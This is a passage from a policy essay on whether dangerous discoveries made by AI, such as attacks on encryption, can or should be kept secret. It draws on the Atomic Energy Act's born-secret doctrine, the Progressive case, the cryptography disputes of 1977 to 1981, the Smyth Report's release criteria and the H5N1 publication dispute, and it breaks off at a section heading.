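The warning itself caused problems. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply on 3 December, and Bitcoin approached its lowest level in two years. Investors knew that the mathematics protecting their holdings might be flawed but couldn't judge how seriously. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi and Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, complained about the silence.

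Privacy International had objected to secrecy of this kind a day before the NSA's announcement. It praised Anthropic for taking its lattice results to independent experts and called that better than secretly sharing methods of breaking encryption with intelligence agencies. The NSA's two roles strengthen this objection, because a weakness that endangers American systems might also help the agency read foreign messages. In *Why do AI companies always make their breakthroughs our problem?*, Guyatt was instead angry that the companies had forced everyone else to replace their encryption and might not pay for it. But he thought they were right to brief governments before going public.

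The case for silence is that defenders need time. Replacing encryption means finding every place an organisation uses it, and some of those places are in equipment that nobody can update. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in order to read it later. Suppose someone sends a message in year t using the old encryption, it has to stay secret for S years, and attackers obtain a working method in year A. The message is exposed if

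t + S > A.

Withholding the method delays the date when attackers get it. A message sent in 2026 that must stay secret for two years is exposed if attackers get the method in 2027, but safe if they get it in 2030. A medical record that must stay secret for thirty years is exposed in both cases if someone has already copied the encrypted file. Withholding the method therefore protects short-lived secrets and allows time to move to new encryption, but does little for old data that must stay secret for decades.

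Defenders also lose less from this silence than they would in many other cases. A doctor may need to identify an unfamiliar poison to treat it, but all the discoveries on Postlethwaite's list call for the same remedy, moving to post-quantum methods, so an organisation can start without knowing which one is real. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

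Some engineering choices do depend on the missing details. Many current systems use a *hybrid* of an elliptic-curve method and ML-KEM, so an attacker has to break both. If the elliptic-curve half is already weak, the hybrid is not much stronger than ML-KEM alone, and Anthropic had just lost some confidence in ML-KEM. An engineer deciding whether to add another safeguard would want to know how weak the elliptic-curve half is. Outside cryptographers cannot help, because they don't have the details to check.

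Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argued in July that this is a good time for public attempts to break encryption. His argument is strong for the lattice standards because organisations are still choosing and installing them. A flaw found now can change what they install, whereas a flaw found in 2035 would mean a second migration. The argument is weaker for RSA and elliptic curves, which are already everywhere and which organisations already have instructions to replace. Publishing a practical attack on them would give defenders little new to do, but it would show attackers how to exploit any organisation that hasn't finished replacing them. This difference supports publishing the lattice papers and, if the other discovery is as serious as the NSA suggested, withholding it for a while.

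It does not support withholding the information indefinitely. Navaie's rules for AI safety research would require a date or condition for reconsidering any such restriction, and the companies gave neither in their joint statement.

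## Can a government make an AI's discovery secret?

The United States government can treat some discoveries as legally secret, whoever made them, but only if they concern nuclear weapons, nuclear materials or nuclear energy. An AI's design for a hydrogen bomb would probably count, but a weakness in RSA or a toxic molecule would not. To keep findings like the latter two secret, officials depend mostly on the custodian's cooperation.

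### Secret from the moment of creation

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 to move nuclear technology from the army to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Act also carried the strict secrecy of the wartime bomb project into peacetime, through a legal category called *Restricted Data*. Congress revised the definition in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is still in force. The wording, which appears in the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982), covers "all data" on three subjects:

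1. how to design, make or use atomic weapons;
2. how to produce special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
3. how to generate energy from that material.

The only exception is data that officials have declassified or removed from the category. The 1946 version was similar but did not mention design.

Ordinary government information becomes secret when an official decides that disclosing it would do damage, but Restricted Data is secret from the start, until an official decides to release it. Lawyers call Restricted Data *born secret* for this reason. The definition depends only on the subject, so it applies regardless of who had the idea, who paid for the work or whether anyone marked the document as classified. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, a glossary entry, paraphrases "all data" as "all information", which suggests that the definition covers concepts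 as well as measurements.

The Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's role, can release information once it finds that publication would pose no "undue risk to the common defense and security". The 1946 test was stricter and allowed release only if publication would not adversely affect security. For information mainly about the military use of weapons, the Department of Defense must also agree. Officials can instead move some information out of Restricted Data and protect it under the ordinary rules. The U.S. Code allows this for intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes, with the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence, and lets officials return some weapon-design information to Restricted Data later. A leak does not declassify information, so a fact published in a newspaper can still be legally secret.

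The penalties for disclosing Restricted Data depend on what the person intended or had reason to expect. Someone who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faces up to life in prison. Someone who only has reason to believe the disclosure will have that effect faces up to ten years. Until 1969, courts could impose the death penalty in the worst cases. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens, and this power matters most for publishers. Creating Restricted Data by accident is not itself a crime.

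### Reaching knowledge the government did not create

The government has applied the doctrine to private companies. KMS Industries, a Michigan company, began work around 1969 on using lasers to squeeze pellets of hydrogen fuel until they fused. The physics overlaps with that of hydrogen bombs, and the AEC told the company that its ideas were Restricted Data. The AEC at first wanted the work stopped, but in 1971 it agreed to let the company continue at its own expense under government security rules. The subsidiary KMS Fusion reported the first laser-driven fusion of this kind in 1974. The company's leading physicist, Keith Brueckner, had previously consulted for the AEC and seen its secrets, so the case is not a pure example of private discovery.

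In the 1990s, the Australian company Silex Systems developed SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers. In 2001, the US Department of Energy determined that some of the company's privately generated information was Restricted Data. The two governments had already signed an agreement on how to protect and share the technology, because American law alone could not have controlled an invention in Sydney. The United States would find it much harder to impose secrecy on a custodian in a country without such an agreement.

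The department had also relaxed the rule for new methods of separating isotopes, which is what SILEX does. Researchers could work openly on most of them until a method showed "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of special nuclear material. So in practice an official often decides when private work becomes secret, even though the statute requires no decision. Companies need that decision because they cannot easily obey a rule without knowing that it applies to them.

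### The hydrogen bomb article

The courts have tested the doctrine only once. In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, an anti-nuclear activist, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Without access to classified documents, Morland had worked out the principle by reading public sources, visiting weapons plants and interviewing people in the industry. He wanted to show that secrecy was preventing public debate about nuclear weapons rather than protecting anything.

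The Department of Energy learned of the draft and said it contained Restricted Data. When the magazine refused to remove the passages, the government sued. It faced a strong constitutional presumption against *prior restraint*, an order that blocks publication rather than punishing it afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court had allowed for exceptions, such as blocking publication of troopships' sailing dates in wartime. In 1971, it had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified the restraint.

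Government lawyers argued that this case was different because Congress had expressly authorised injunctions against disclosing Restricted Data. They said that some of Morland's information was not public, and that even if all of it had been, he had combined it into something new and dangerous. They also argued that the harm would be immediate and irreparable, since another country could use the article to build a hydrogen bomb sooner. The magazine replied that the government could not suppress conclusions anyone could draw from library materials, and that a country capable of building such a weapon would not need the article.

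In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publishing the article. He accepted that it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb requires large industry and skilled scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would infringe freedom of speech, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war.

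The comparison is less decisive than it looks. If *p* is the chance that publication leads to a war that would not otherwise happen, *W* is the loss from that war and *C* is the cost of censorship, it favours an injunction whenever

p × W > C.

If a judge treats *W* as practically unlimited, even a tiny *p* is enough to justify suppression, and the government hardly has to prove anything about the article itself. Judges could use the same reasoning to suppress a great deal of biology.

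On 16 September 1979, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a long letter by Charles Hansen, a programmer who had worked out many of the ideas in Morland's article. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. Because the case became moot, no higher court decided whether Congress can make information secret from the moment it is created. Warren was willing to enforce that doctrine, but his decision does not bind other courts.

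By going to court, the government also effectively confirmed that Morland had got something important right. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard, and it arises whenever officials have to single out a finding to suppress it.

### If an AI designed a nuclear weapon

Suppose a scientific oracle, asked an innocent question about plasma physics, describes a workable hydrogen bomb. No person designed it, and no classified document was in the training data. There is a straightforward argument that the design is still Restricted Data, because the definition covers all data on weapon design and does not require a human author. The design would also be just as useful to a foreign state as one produced by a person.

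An experiment in the 1960s supports this reading. The government asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public information, to see how easily another country could do the same. It gave them clearances for nuclear secrets before they began, because anything they invented would be secret under the Act. An oracle trained on public text would be doing something similar to what these physicists and Morland did, so the government's argument about assembling public facts would apply to it directly.

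The case against is partly that it is unclear what counts as data. A language model can produce a detailed design that is nonsense. If nonsense counts as Restricted Data, the category would also cover implausible designs in science fiction. If only correct designs count, a custodian cannot tell whether it holds a legal secret without asking someone who knows, and the answer would itself be sensitive. Early nuclear scientists complained that they often could not tell what they were allowed to publish, which is a milder version of a problem that an oracle could raise far more often.

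Criminal liability is also difficult to establish, because the penalties apply to people who disclose information with a certain intent or with reason to expect harm. A company may not know what its model wrote in an automatic answer to a stranger. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if the company had read the design before posting it online, or had left the service running after officials warned it that the model was producing such designs.

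The First Amendment might protect a machine's output less than it protected Morland if that output is nobody's speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. But the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information, and a custodian who decides to publish a finding is a human speaker even if an AI wrote every word. The lack of a human author therefore matters more when a model answers a user automatically than when a custodian chooses to publish.

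On balance, the text of the Atomic Energy Act and past practice favour treating a credible AI weapon design as Restricted Data. Whether courts would let the government enforce that against a publisher is as uncertain as it was in 1979. A custodian who found such a design would be unwise to take the legal risk of emailing it to colleagues for advice.

The US government and at least one developer already try to stop models from producing sensitive nuclear information. According to Digi24's *Guvernul SUA se teme că AI-ul ar putea crea o armă nucleară*, a Romanian account of interviews with Wired, Anthropic tested Claude in a highly secure environment run by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. Anthropic then built a filter for worrying conversations from a list of risk indicators and technical details supplied by the NNSA.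 It took months to adjust the filter so that it did not block legitimate questions about nuclear power or medical isotopes. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, questioned whether largely unregulated companies should have access to such sensitive information. Because the NNSA supplies the list, the company does not have to recognise a secret it has never seen, but outsiders cannot check the list.

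### What covers other fields

Biology, chemistry and cryptography have no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. The government has several narrower powers, and each depends on something the custodian has done, such as taking a contract or applying for a patent.

| Rule | When it applies | Effect on a company's own unpublished finding |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | The government owns, produced, commissioned or controls the information | Usually none, unless the company worked for the government or gave it control |
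| Invention Secrecy Act | Someone applies for a patent | None if the company does not apply |
| Export controls | Controlled technology goes abroad or to a foreign person | Can limit who receives it |
| NSDD-189 | The government funds fundamental research | None; it limits what funding agencies can restrict |

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs ordinary classification. An authorised official must decide that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. Weaknesses in widely used encryption would clearly be related to it, so the more important limit is that the government must own or control the information, or have had it produced.

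This limit explains why officials could only ask Ekins for his list of toxic molecules. If he had handed it over, they could have classified their own analysis of it, but reading a copy would not have made his original a government secret. The government could avoid this limit by hiring a company to do the research or by buying the result. It could also offer secret information to people who first sign a promise not to disclose it. Courts have enforced similar promises. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld the government's claim to a former CIA officer's book profits because he had broken an agreement to submit his writing for review.

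The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers inventions that the government did not fund. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies, and if an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it. Violating an order is punishable by up to two years in prison. Inventors can claim compensation for losses caused by an order.

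The Act starts from a patent application, which leaves a gap for AI findings. Someone who discovers a faster way to break a cipher may have nothing to patent, because American law does not grant patents on abstract mathematics. A federal appeals court also held in 2022 that an AI cannot be named as the inventor on a patent. A person who contributed enough to the invention could still apply, but a custodian could avoid a secrecy order by not filing.

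Export controls restrict the transfer of weapons technology and sensitive civilian technology to foreigners, including those working in the United States, so they can divide a laboratory by nationality. Such a division would be disruptive. For example, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Trump administration briefly cut foreigners off from Mythos, an Anthropic model, including some of the people who had invented it. The civilian rules are a weak way to keep a finding secret because they generally do not apply to published information, so a custodian may be able to escape them by publishing the finding.

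President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in 1985 to keep federally funded fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Under the directive, research results were either open or classified. It defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. An AI company's private research usually falls outside it, because the company paid for the work and companies often keep results to themselves. The directive therefore protects a university laboratory running an oracle on a federal grant more than it protects Anthropic or OpenAI.

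To stop one of those companies from publishing a weakness in encryption, officials would therefore have to ask a court for a prior restraint without the clear statute they had in the *Progressive* case. They might succeed if they could show that publication would let criminals empty bank accounts the next day. They would struggle to show this for Anthropic's lattice papers, whose attack is far from practical.

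### The cryptography dispute of 1977 to 1981

The government has already tried to control discoveries in cryptography, a field that no born-secret law covers. Intelligence agencies did most serious research in the field until the 1970s, when academics invented public-key encryption, including RSA, and began to publish.

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was organising meetings on cryptography, that publishing research in the field could violate arms-export rules. Reporters at *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the National Security Agency, which said he had acted on his own. Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, consulted Stanford's lawyers and presented two students' papers himself at a conference that autumn so that he would bear the legal risk instead of them. Nobody prosecuted him. In 1978 Justice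 Department lawyers concluded that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required scientists to get permission before publishing their own unclassified ideas on cryptography.

Secrecy orders worked little better. George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received one after applying for a patent on an encryption device. So did three engineers in Seattle who wanted to sell an inexpensive voice scrambler. Both orders caused a public outcry, and officials lifted them within the year, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The report also describes a funding dispute that began in 1975, when a researcher asked the National Science Foundation whether only the NSA could legally fund cryptography research. The foundation's lawyers found no basis for such a restriction.

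Admiral Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA in 1977, considered asking Congress for new powers but concluded that it was unlikely to grant them, so he turned to negotiation. In 1981, a group of academics and officials convened by the American Council on Education proposed that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask an author to change or withhold a paper, and an advisory committee would consider disagreements, but the author could still refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he opposed any such restraint.

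The scheme lasted about a decade, then broke down as civilian cryptography grew. A 1989 case showed its weakness. Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented, had designed two ciphers at Xerox, and the company agreed not to publish his paper after the NSA objected. A copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who had not agreed to withhold it, and he posted it online.

Voluntary secrecy may be easier to maintain for AI findings than it was for academic cryptography. In 1981 the NSA needed cooperation from a growing number of researchers whose careers depended on publishing. In 2026 it could approach a few companies that already keep many results private and want good relations with the government. But a university or foreign laboratory that hasn't agreed to secrecy could reach the same result and publish it.

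The dispute also shows how hard it would be to write a born-secret law for cryptography. A law covering "all data concerning weaknesses in encryption" would make secret a student's answer to a homework problem and the failed attacks that give cryptographers confidence in a method. A narrower law might cover only practical attacks on systems in use, but someone would have to decide whether each finding qualified, so findings would no longer be secret automatically. Nuclear weapons are easier to define, and far fewer people need to understand their design to do ordinary work.

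### Requests without a known legal order

There appears to have been no prominent proposal in 2025 or 2026 to make AI findings secret from birth. The nearest measure concerns information the government produces. According to a June 2026 letter published by Senator Budd's office (2026), an executive order directed agencies to create a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The director of the NSA decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The letter argued that making such findings open benefits future researchers. Executive Order 13526 clearly allows the government to classify its own test results, but doing so does not make a company's separate discovery secret.

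Officials have also intervened before models reach the public. In August 2026 the administration told leading developers that it would review new models for dangerous uses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Information reported that OpenAI had limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that this was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. These measures affect who can use a model, but they suggest that a company may comply with a government request even when no law clearly requires it to.

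The NSA's reported request that OpenAI and Anthropic pause their cryptography research may also have no legal power behind it. None is publicly known, and Cornelißen describes only a request. According to Faisal's summary of a Financial Times report, private breakthroughs at the two companies prompted the agency's public warning. Those breakthroughs are not Restricted Data, because they do not concern nuclear technology. A secrecy order would require a patent application, and nobody has reported one.

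Some people may be keeping quiet about the discoveries because they promised to. Soghoian's understanding, in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), is that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that Cloudflare's chief executive confirmed his company received a briefing. Neither account establishes whether the obligation comes from classification, a private agreement or a wish to stay on good terms.

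A request can still put pressure on a company that depends on the government for contracts or permission. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may try to persuade private organisations but may not coerce them into suppressing speech. Whether the NSA's request was coercive would depend on what the agency said would happen if the companies refused, and that is not public.

The reported terms could also give the government more legal control over later findings. The NSA reportedly wanted a small team. If that team worked under a government contract or used classified information, officials could classify much of what it discovered, including results the company could have published if it had found them on its own.

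## How did officials choose what to reveal about the atomic bomb?

In August 1945, within days of bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States government published an account of how it had made the bombs. The account became known as the *Smyth Report*, after its author, the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Congress had not yet created the legal category of Restricted Data, so officials had no atomic energy law to guide what they withheld. They wrote their own criteria for what to release, then built a larger system that sorted the project's research topic by topic.

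### Why publish anything?

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, proposed the report, and Smyth agreed in March 1944 to write it without knowing whether it would ever be published. In *The Smyth Report*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2017) identifies two arguments for releasing it.

Bush and Conant argued that a democracy could not make sensible decisions about atomic energy without basic facts. Smyth made the same case in his preface, reproduced in the Nuclear Museum's *Smyth Report*. He wrote the report for engineers and scientists, who could explain the subject to their fellow citizens.

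General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted the Smyth Report in order to protect secrets. About 500,000 people had worked on the project, and many of them would want to talk once the bombs were in the news. They could discuss anything in the report, but Groves's foreword threatened severe penalties under the Espionage Act for disclosing more. Groves had tried to keep all information from local newspapers at Hanford, the plutonium production site, and learned that reporters dug up a great deal anyway but were usually satisfied if he gave them a little.

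Groves also wanted the report to name more people. According to Wellerstein's *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012), Groves feared that scientists and contractors who felt cheated of credit would give away secrets while claiming it. A Secrecy News review (2021) of Wellerstein's later book quotes his conclusion that "disclosure could be a form of control as well".

On 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, Bush, Conant and Groves went to the White House with the secretaries of war and state and gave President Truman the arguments for and against releasing the report. Bush recalled that Truman stared at the ceiling, said he regretted having to make such decisions, and told them to release it. Journalists received copies two days later.

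### The tests for each item

Smyth and Richard Tolman, a physicist who advised Groves, drew up the tests in spring 1945. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, reproduces them. They fall into three categories, each with two alternatives:

1. The item is important to a reasonable understanding of the whole project, or it has true scientific interest and would probably help American scientists.
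2. Competent scientists generally know it already, or they could deduce or guess it from existing knowledge and the fact that the project succeeded.
3. It has no real bearing on making atomic bombs, or a small group could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year. "Small" meant 15 people, no more than five of them senior.

Officials ruled out anything about the actual construction of a bomb.

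Quist says an item had to meet one condition in every category. But the text he reproduces puts "or" between the second and third, which gives a looser rule:

useful and (already known or guessable, or harmless or easily rediscovered).

The two versions of the rule differ on, for example, whether to reveal which industrial processes had worked. Competent scientists might have guessed this, but it clearly bore on making bombs, and no college laboratory could have established it in a year, so the strict version would have kept it out of the report. The published report described the processes in outline, so officials seem to have applied something closer to the looser version.

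The condition about a college laboratory is an early attempt to estimate *rediscovery time*, how long someone else would take to reach a withheld finding independently. It allows at most 15 person-years of work. Withholding a fact gains little if a rival could find it that easily. Officials were still adjusting the wording on 31 July, when they changed "can be deduced" to "will surely be deduced".

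Smyth began with a very complete draft and cut it afterwards. He wrote in a short 1962 memoir, *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, that Tolman then checked the final version paragraph by paragraph against the written criteria.

### What went in and what stayed out

The Smyth Report covered the Manhattan Project's administrative history, the physics of fission and chain reactions, and the general principles of producing uranium-235 and plutonium. It left out weapon design, nearly all the metallurgy, and much of the chemistry and engineering. It included only two paragraphs on the Hanford plutonium plant, which used about a fifth of the project's resources.

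The chapter on gaseous diffusion, one way of enriching uranium, is typical. It explains the physical principle and some basic calculations, but not the special barriers the process needed or how engineers stopped a highly corrosive gas from destroying the plant. Wellerstein notes that an untrained reader could take it for a detailed account.

Groves wanted to exclude the metallurgy because an average scientist could not get the materials needed for such work. This is the college-laboratory test in reverse, with results withheld if they are hard to reproduce, since publishing those would save a rival the most effort. Smyth admitted to Robert Oppenheimer that he was "not entirely clear" how to apply the criterion.

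The choice of topics also shaped how people remember the project. Rebecca Press Schwartz, a historian whose dissertation Wellerstein discusses, argues that the Smyth Report made the bomb look like the work of physicists, and that later histories repeated this bias. Chemists and metallurgists sent Smyth angry letters for years. In *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, von Hippel defends the report as accurate. That is a fair answer to the charge of misinformation, but accurate statements can still give a misleading picture together. Smyth warned in the preface that secrecy had affected the emphasis, but readers could not see where the cuts were.

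### The sentence about reactor poisoning

Some products of fission absorb the neutrons that sustain a chain reaction, an effect physicists call *poisoning*. The first edition of the Smyth Report, of about 1,000 copies, said that an unforeseen poisoning effect had very nearly prevented the Hanford reactors from operating. Groves had considered this information a borderline case for release. Someone evidently reconsidered, because the sentence was missing from the edition Princeton University Press published in September 1945.

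The Soviet Union quickly produced a Russian translation, which it said followed the Princeton edition. It mostly did, but it included the missing sentence. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who examined the translation in 1948, concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had studied the report in great detail and that the information was certainly compromised. The deletion had not kept the sentence secret, and anyone comparing the editions could infer that it was important. The censors were also inconsistent, since the British edition and a 1947 American government reprint reportedly kept the sentence.

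In 1962 Smyth cited xenon's unusually strong absorption of neutrons, the cause of the problem, as a major secret that the report had not disclosed. The report's sentence about the problem did not mention xenon, but a reactor designer who read that poisoning had nearly stopped Hanford would still know to look for the cause before building anything.

### From one report to a guide

The *Smyth Report* did not resolve what to do with thousands of unpublished wartime documents. In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to lead a committee on declassification. Its seven members were all scientists, including Oppenheimer and three Nobel laureates. They delivered their first report within three weeks.

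The officials did not believe that concealing scientific information could strengthen the country in the long term. They accepted that there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that it would weaken the country "disastrously" perhaps twenty years later. They were more willing to release information if it would benefit science and technology, or if outsiders already knew it or could easily obtain it. They were less willing if release would harm military security, America's position in international discussions or its patents. They then sorted topics into three classes. John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who became one of the senior reviewers, gave examples in *Physics Today* in 1950.

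| Class | Recommendation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | Release immediately | Elementary chain-reaction theory, medical research, many general-purpose instruments |
| II | Release at a date that depends on the risk of war | Nuclear properties of certain isotopes, operation of production plants |
| III | Keep secret until the threat of atomic war really falls | Weapon design, stockpiles, production figures |

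The committee suggested using its list as a *declassification guide*, a document that tells reviewers which topics they may release and which they must withhold. Groves's office issued the first one on 30 March 1946. A guide can set different rules for different facts about the same substance. For the most sensitive materials, the committee put most of the chemistry, metallurgy and ordinary physics in Class I, most of the nuclear properties in Class II, and the technology in Classes II and III. A reviewer could therefore approve a paper on the chemistry of such a material but would have to stop one that also explained how to produce it in quantity.

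Each document went first to the director of the organisation responsible for it and then to a reviewer who knew the field. If they disagreed, a senior reviewer decided. If they agreed, the director sent a recommendation to a central declassification office, which made the final decision. Reviewers received only the guide for their own area, because the complete list gave an overall picture of the project. Manley explains that nobody can define exactly what is secret without revealing some of it.

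People also disagreed about how to apply the guides. At first the army would not release anything the guide did not specifically list as unclassified. Manley complained in July 1946 that a guide should support expert judgement instead of trying to cover every possible point, and the army soon agreed. Reviewers still faced difficult judgements, such as whether to keep the project's value for a nuclear constant secret if it was good to 2% and scientists had known the constant to within 10% before the war. Some reviewers thought that collecting harmless facts in one volume was more dangerous than publishing them separately. Manley replied that a reasonably active competitor could make the collection himself.

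In 1947, about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed roughly 1,200 documents and recommended declassifying more than 1,000. People presumably submitted the papers they expected to pass, so the share of all wartime documents that could be released may have been lower. From 1948, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) also treated all work in some fields as unclassified from the start, or "born declassified", as Manley called it.

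The committee expected its judgements to change with general knowledge, technology and international relations. Officials revised the guides repeatedly, and American, British and Canadian officials met roughly once a year to keep their rules consistent. The Department of Energy said in the 1990s that its predecessors had declassified all the basic science by 1953 and everything about civilian nuclear power by 1959.

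Officials abused the system despite its good criteria. In 1947 and 1948, AEC officials withheld documents about radiation experiments on people because they feared lawsuits and embarrassment, neither of which was among the committee's criteria. An AI company reviewing its own findings would have similar temptations.

### Did the report help the Soviet Union?

Several prominent Americans thought the report gave away too much. David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, called it a serious breach of security, and President Eisenhower complained that it contained too many details. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress that using the bomb had disclosed half of the scientific secrets and the report had disclosed half of the rest.

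James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, was reluctant to see the report published but eventually agreed, estimating that it would save a foreign government no more than three months. His estimate may have been too low for a country starting from nothing. The Americans had pursued several expensive ways of producing bomb material without knowing which would work, and a reader of the report could concentrate on those that did. Critics at the time objected that Groves was protecting details that anyone who started work would discover, while publishing the broad plan that showed them where to start.

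Soviet scientists had better sources than the Smyth report. Von Hippel points out that two spies, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, supplied the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which the Soviet Union copied for its first test. He thinks other countries found the report useful for teaching but had to work out the details themselves. Smyth wrote that the revelations about the spies removed any doubt he had about publishing. He thought neither his report nor espionage mattered much compared with knowing the basic principles and being certain that a bomb could work.

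Because of the spying, the report probably added little to what the Soviet project already had. That doesn't justify the decision to publish, because the officials who approved the report did not know how much the spies had passed on and had to rely on estimates like Chadwick's. By those estimates, withholding the report would have delayed a rival by only a few months, and an informed debate was worth more than that delay. Smyth argued that Congress could hardly have debated civilian control of atomic energy without the report. The case for publishing would have been weaker if a rival without spies had been close to building a bomb.

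### What an AI's custodian could copy

A custodian could adopt much of this procedure. It could write its criteria before it has a finding to defend, and have someone other than the author check each item against them. It could then release whatever passes without waiting to settle the difficult cases. The Tolman committee tied later releases to international events rather than to fixed dates. A custodian would do better to set a review date for everything it withholds.

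The 1945 tests work surprisingly well on the toxic molecules that MegaSyn generated. The idea of reversing a drug-design program passes them, because it is essential to the warning and specialists considered it obvious. The list of molecules arguably fails the test of usefulness, since readers could understand the warning without it. Ekins and his colleagues divided the material in much the same way.

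The other tests would have allowed the list to be released, however, because Urbina produced it overnight, which is far easier than a year's work for 15 people. Groves was worried about foreign governments, which gained almost nothing from a fact that a college laboratory could discover. A custodian of biological or chemical findings may be worried about a small group of attackers, for whom a year of skilled laboratory work could be a serious obstacle. Using the test on such a finding could release exactly what the attackers lack.

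The procedure also works badly when just knowing that something is possible is dangerous. Groves told Congress that the "big secret" was that the bomb worked, and Hiroshima had disclosed that before anyone read Smyth's report. If an AI company discovered a practical way to break RSA, no public event would have already revealed that it was possible. The company could publish a paper without the algorithm, but other researchers would still learn that an attack exists and is worth searching for. Even a guide entry telling reviewers to withhold the attack would reveal to them that it exists.

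## Why were the H5N1 influenza papers published after a call to redact them?

The officials who edited the *Smyth Report* wrote their criteria before releasing anything, and the government controlled the work the report described. US officials had no such criteria or control in 2011, when two teams of virologists submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. A government advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Three months later, the board withdrew most of that advice, and the journals published both papers with their methods and data.

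### What the two teams wanted to learn

H5N1 is a type of influenza that mainly infects birds. By 2011 it had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it very rarely passed from one person to another. Virologists did not know whether it could evolve to do so easily. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin tried to find out, with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Both groups modified the virus and tested it in ferrets, which researchers use to study how influenza might spread between people. Each group produced viruses that spread between ferrets through the air.

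Health officials learned from the result that an H5N1 pandemic was a real possibility. They also learned which genetic changes laboratories could look for in samples from birds and people. Security experts worried that someone could copy the same changes into a virus.

The papers were harder to redact than the MegaSyn commentary because a laboratory checking H5N1 samples for dangerous changes needs to know what the changes are.

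### From redaction to publication

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises US agencies, reviewed both manuscripts in autumn 2011. By then the central result was no longer secret. *H5N1*, an online timeline of the dispute, lists magazine reports from September on Fouchier's work.

On 20 December, NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) announced the board's advice that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit details that would let someone with harmful intentions repeat the experiments. The advice was not binding. The government also promised to set up secure access to the details for people with a legitimate need, and *Science* said its response would depend heavily on that plan. Board members and others called the recommendation a first, according to *US government urges journals to omit details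 of two H5N1 studies*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre.

On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They later extended the pause, which lasted about a year. It gave governments time to talk but did not settle what should happen to the two finished manuscripts.

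The World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting of mostly influenza scientists and health officials in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. The authors presented unpublished data. The participants concluded that publishing the full papers after a delay would be better than publishing redacted versions quickly.

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. Akst reported in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* that the director of NIH and the US health secretary accepted the advice on 20 April.

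Fouchier still needed permission from the Dutch government, which said that sending the revised manuscript to *Science*, in Washington, counted as exporting sensitive technology under European Union rules and required a licence. Fouchier argued that the rules exempted basic scientific research, but he applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

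Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed an export licence. A Dutch district court sided with the government in 2013. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether he had needed a licence. The dispute showed that a government might use export controls to delay or block a paper without classifying it. The Dutch government applied its rules before publication, when an exemption for published information did not yet apply.

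### Why the board changed its mind

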